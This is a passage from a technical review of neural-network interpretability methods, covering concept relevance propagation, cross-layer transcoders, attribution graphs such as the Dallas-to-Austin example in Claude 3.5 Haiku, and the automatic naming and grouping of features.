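Guessing would give 50% accuracy. CRP's overall accuracy was significantly higher than every other method's. People who saw integrated gradients were the most confident but had the worst results. Those who saw CRP rated its explanations the least clear.

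This supports the 2018 claim that attribution to hidden layers is useful when readers can see what the channels respond to. It doesn't isolate the benefit of the examples, because no group saw CRP's channel heatmaps without examples. The participants also knew which artefact to look for, and finding an unexpected one would be harder.

### Successors and alternatives

A drawback of choosing examples by relevance is that a channel's entry depends on the class being explained. Kim and colleagues object that CRP gives fragmented, class-specific views. Their method measures contributions between two hidden layers without involving the output. A fixed dictionary is also easier to learn, since each unit always has the same picture.

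CRP's rules can also be used without a class. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies them to a network that reads DNA sequences. To show which DNA bases affect the score for a cell type through a particular unit, the program starts from that score. To show what the unit detects in general, it starts from the unit's own activation, so later layers don't affect the result.

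Other researchers have extended CRP's explanations. *LLEXICORP* (2025) uses CRP's channels, contributions, heatmaps and example images to build explanations for end users. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) discusses an extension of CRP that summarises a network's predictions over a whole dataset as a set of typical patterns.

The 2025 study of CLIP by Dreyer and colleagues returned to activation times gradient and combined it with sparse autoencoder features. The researchers used this combination to examine a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, built on a medical version of CLIP. Two of the features that contributed most to its decisions respond to red or pink backgrounds. When the researchers made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other skin lesions rose from 68.1%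 to 82.8%. This confirmed that the classifier treated redness as evidence against melanoma. They then trained another classifier with random variation along the direction of the red feature. Its accuracy on melanomas fell by only about 5 percentage points when the images became redder, compared with about 21 for the original.

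## Attribution graphs in language models

Attribution can also trace a language model's answer back through its hidden layers to the words of the prompt. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram whose nodes are features, tokens and possible outputs. Its arrows show how much each node contributed to later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. Following a graph's arrows is much like clicking from channel to channel in the 2018 display.

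### Replacing the hidden units

A language model alternates between attention layers, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. The neurons in MLP layers are often polysemantic.

A *transcoder* replaces the neurons of an MLP layer with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It takes the layer's input and predicts its output, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations. This makes attribution simpler, because the transcoder's features take the place of the nonlinear neurons that would still lie between one set of sparse autoencoder features and the next.

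Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer but can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k → ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

Here a(k) lists the feature activations at layer k, and D(k → ℓ) contains the vectors that those features add at layer ℓ. Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder.

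Cross-layer features make the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders replaced this chain with features in the first layer.

In an 18-layer research model, when the largest transcoder, with 10 million features, replaced every MLP layer, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about 50% of test prompts. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong at each layer and token, and show these corrections in the graph as *error nodes*. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one, and the scaling factors that normalise activations, at the values the original model had on that prompt. The corrected model gives exactly the same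 output as the original, though it may compute it differently.

### The contribution of one feature to another

Once these parts are fixed, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold above which each feature becomes active. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and the weight is

w(s → t) = Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) eₜ, summed over the layers ℓ from the source up to the target

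The source adds the vector dₛ(ℓ) at layer ℓ, and the target measures the residual stream along the direction eₜ. The matrix J(ℓ) describes how the fixed parts of the model carry a change from the source's token to the target's.

This is still activation times gradient, but it avoids path dependence because it explains the target's weighted sum before the threshold is applied. In an invented example, a feature represents Texas and becomes active when its sum exceeds 1.

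| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "State" feature | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "Capital" feature | 5 | −0.02 | −0.1 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to the Texas feature's activation, 2.9. Without the Dallas feature, the sum would be 0.9, which is too low to keep the Texas feature on, so its activation would fall by 2.9 rather than by the Dallas feature's contribution of 2.0. The arrows divide up the sum exactly, but they don't always predict the effect of removing a source.

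A complete graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes but reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes.

### From examples to named nodes

At this stage each node is only a numbered feature. To name it, the researchers look at the passages that activate it most, passages that activate it less strongly, and the output tokens that it most promotes and suppresses. The easiest to name are the features common in early layers that respond to particular words, and the features common in late layers that promote particular tokens. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and naming them may require looking at the features they connect to. Ameisen and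 colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

The researchers then merge similar features into one node, called a *supernode*. For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. These differences don't matter for an acronym, which uses only the initial D, so the researchers treat the three as one. They also tried to group features automatically, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

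### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known attribution graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used it to test whether the model works out the state first or has memorised a link between the two cities. The paper's transcoder had 30 million features.

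The next table describes one feature from each of four groups, as reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

| Group | One of its features | Main evidence for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Active on phrases that mean "capital" in several languages | The passages that activate it |
| Texas | Active in contexts related to Texas but not to one city | The passages that activate it |
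| Say Austin | Active on landmarks in central Texas, and promotes the token "Austin" | The tokens it promotes |
| Say a capital | Often active just before the name of a country's capital, such as Warsaw | The tokens that follow |

In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some help from features for the word "state". Separately, the capital features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both raise the score for "Austin", partly by activating the "say Austin" features. The graph also has a direct arrow from Dallas to "say Austin", so the model appears to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

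The researchers tested this account on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Suppressing the Dallas features also suppressed the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected. The model then answered with other state capitals, mainly Albany and Sacramento. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

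In the most persuasive test, they replaced one state with another. They found the features for California in the graph for the same question about Oakland. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. Other replacements also worked:

| Replacement for Texas | Strength of the new features | Answer | Probability |
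|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain these answers. The later steps must be able to find a state's capital, whichever city the prompt mentions. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas rather than the shortcut. The last three replacements needed much stronger changes, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places other than American states may fit less naturally into this part of the computation.

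### What a feature responds to and what it does

The "say a capital" features reveal a gap in dictionaries that show only what activates a unit. Take an invented feature of this kind, with bold type marking the tokens on which it is active:

- The two sides held talks **in** Paris
- She took the night train **to** Warsaw
- Our flight **from** Canberra was late

The same kind of word follows the marked word in each passage. Someone who looked only at the marked words would miss this and label the feature "prepositions".

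This problem affected many automatic labels on Neuronpedia. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature that the site's older labelling method called "citation numbers". In the top examples, the token after the most active one was always "8". A new method, which also gives the labelling model a list of the tokens that follow the most active ones, produced the label "say 8". The tokens that the feature promotes would not have helped, because they had nothing to do with the number 8. For another feature, the promoted tokens were the better clue, since they were all cities, while the older label was a mixture of locations, political words and code. Lin warns that the new method may miss subtle patterns across longer passages, since it often uses lists of tokens without their context.

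Interpreting a feature by the tokens that follow its examples can also lead to mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that is active when a model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They initially thought it represented any sum ending in 5, because such sums came next in the examples. They could correct the mistake by plotting the feature's activation on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for any sum ending in 5 would also be active for 7 + 8. Most features can't be checked this way, because there is no complete list of relevant inputs.

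*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares the usual method, which labels features from the examples that activate them most, with two methods that label features from their effects on the model's output. Combining all three methods gave the descriptions that best predicted both what activates a feature and how it affects the output. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones, and the two together sometimes suggested a meaning that neither suggested alone.

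### Descriptions from weights

A feature's weights also provide information about it, without any examples. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compute two lists of tokens for each feature. One contains the input tokens whose vectors best match the direction the feature responds to. The other contains the output tokens whose scores rise most when the feature is active.

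In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers tended to have coherent input lists, while features in late layers tended to have coherent output lists. The share of features with a coherent output list rose from near zero in the first layers to more than 50% in the last. This fits the pattern in attribution graphs, where features near the prompt respond to words and features near the answer promote them. In an experiment that confirmed the output lists, removing a feature with a coherent list changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for removing a comparison feature active at the same position.

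In two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of features passed the test for a coherent output list, although this share depends on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. Some features instead influence which tokens the next attention layer attends to, and they can do this very precisely without corresponding to any recognisable word.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adds a check to the weight-based approach by running the model on each candidate input token and discarding those that don't activate the feature. For features that don't depend on context, the resulting descriptions are at least as good as those from existing methods.

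They handle other features by improving the examples. For each passage, they calculate which earlier tokens contributed to the feature's activation through attention, and hide the rest before a language model writes the description. If a feature is active on references to something already mentioned, both the reference and the earlier mention stay visible. They also group passages by the parts of the model that activated the feature, so that passages with different causes can get separate descriptions.

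### Automating the names and groups

Annotating one graph can take a researcher an hour or two, so recent work has tried to automate it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces neurons instead of transcoder features and groups them by what they do in the computation.

The ADAG paper argues that a neuron's top examples and promoted tokens are too local to describe it, because the neuron may depend on words much earlier in the text and affect words much later. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. ADAG therefore gives each neuron two profiles for each prompt. The input profile shows how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron, and the output profile shows how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.

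Two neurons should go together only if both profiles match. To ensure this, ADAG replaces negative similarities with zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

Here p is the similarity of the input profiles and q that of the output profiles. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, their harmonic mean is 0.72. If q is −0.3, because one neuron promotes what the other suppresses, the result is zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.3. With standard clustering methods, 10% to 23% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output, but almost none did with the harmonic mean.

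For the Dallas question, ADAG found a group that a language model labelled "Dallas Texas". Switching it off reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off another group, labelled "capital city first token", changed the answer to "Texas". These results match the earlier manual analysis.

Arora and colleagues also compared automatic descriptions with a human expert's for eight groups that people had assembled. A language model scored each description by using it to predict the group's profiles. On inputs, the automatic and expert descriptions scored about equally well, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. On outputs, the automatic descriptions scored higher, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. But the researchers kept the best of 20 automatic attempts, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the expert.

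Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from five example passages and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. The model then receives the prompt, its likely completions and the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, and sorts these features into named groups. It assigns the remaining features in batches, then cleans up the groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one.

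The researchers ran the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about American states and half about other countries. It produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed the relevant features, and in the third the graph contained none. The groups contained features that mattered to the answer, since switching the groups off made the correct answer less likely and doubling their activation made it more likely. This result, along with the instruction that GPT-5 mini take names from the feature descriptions, is evidence that it didn't simply invent a suitable group because it knew that Dallas is in Texas.

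Patel and colleagues also compared the automatic groups with groups made by people on 15 other graphs, using two tests. In the first, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. In the second, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Groups | Correct features | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
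| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Made automatically from the top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The first test favours the automatic groups, because it checks whether features in a group have similar descriptions, which is how GPT-5 mini formed its groups. People may put features together because they play the same part in the graph, even if their descriptions differ. The second test shows almost no difference.

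### What names leave out

The names given to groups of features can be coherent and easy to match to examples, yet reveal almost nothing about how a model reaches its answer. Arithmetic is a clear case. Earlier graphs had shown that language models add numbers along parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to about 200 additions, only 12 of the 1,885 group names referred to a step in the arithmetic. Most referred to symbols in the prompt, such as "plus sign". On a sample of 20 of these graphs, a language model could still match features to groups 87% of the time.

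A label can also misrepresent a group's role. Arora and colleagues applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to recommend taking several pills at once. Switching off one group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", reduced the rate of harmful answers from 28% to zero. The researchers think this group is responsible for following instructions in general, although its label suggests that the harmful advice came from the model's representation of medicine.

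The names in a graph also depend on the prompt. In a graph for the question of which sport Michael Jordan plays, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Including it is reasonable because the feature contributes to the answer and synergy has nothing to do with the prompt. But anyone who treated the name as permanent would misread the feature in other graphs.

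The same name in two graphs may refer to different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that one might call "say during" is active in only some of the contexts in which the model produces the word. A reader who sees this name in two graphs has to open the entries to find out whether the features are the same.

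### How closely a graph matches the model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may compute the same answer differently from the original model. The shortened Copenhagen graph may be an example. With separate transcoders for each layer, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several steps, but this interaction disappeared in the cross-layer version. If the original model works through those steps, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but less accurate.

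Part of the computation also remains unexplained. In one graph for the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced through features to the words of the prompt. The rest started at error nodes, which have no examples and no incoming arrows. In another case, a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

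Attribution graphs also don't explain why the model attends where it does, because they hold the attention patterns fixed. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph shows that the model copied the letter from the right option, but not how it recognised that option. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when the suppression of a feature explains the answer. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

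A graph is therefore a set of hypotheses that researchers have to test by changing features in the original model. On average, the graphs predict the effects of such changes fairly well. The estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. Predictions are reasonably accurate one layer after the change but get much worse over many layers.

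Some confirmations are also weaker than they look. The usual technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento. But even these experiments usually alter a whole group of features at once, and Ameisen and colleagues typically choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. The experiments are good evidence that a group such as Texas matters, but much weaker evidence that each arrow has the right size.
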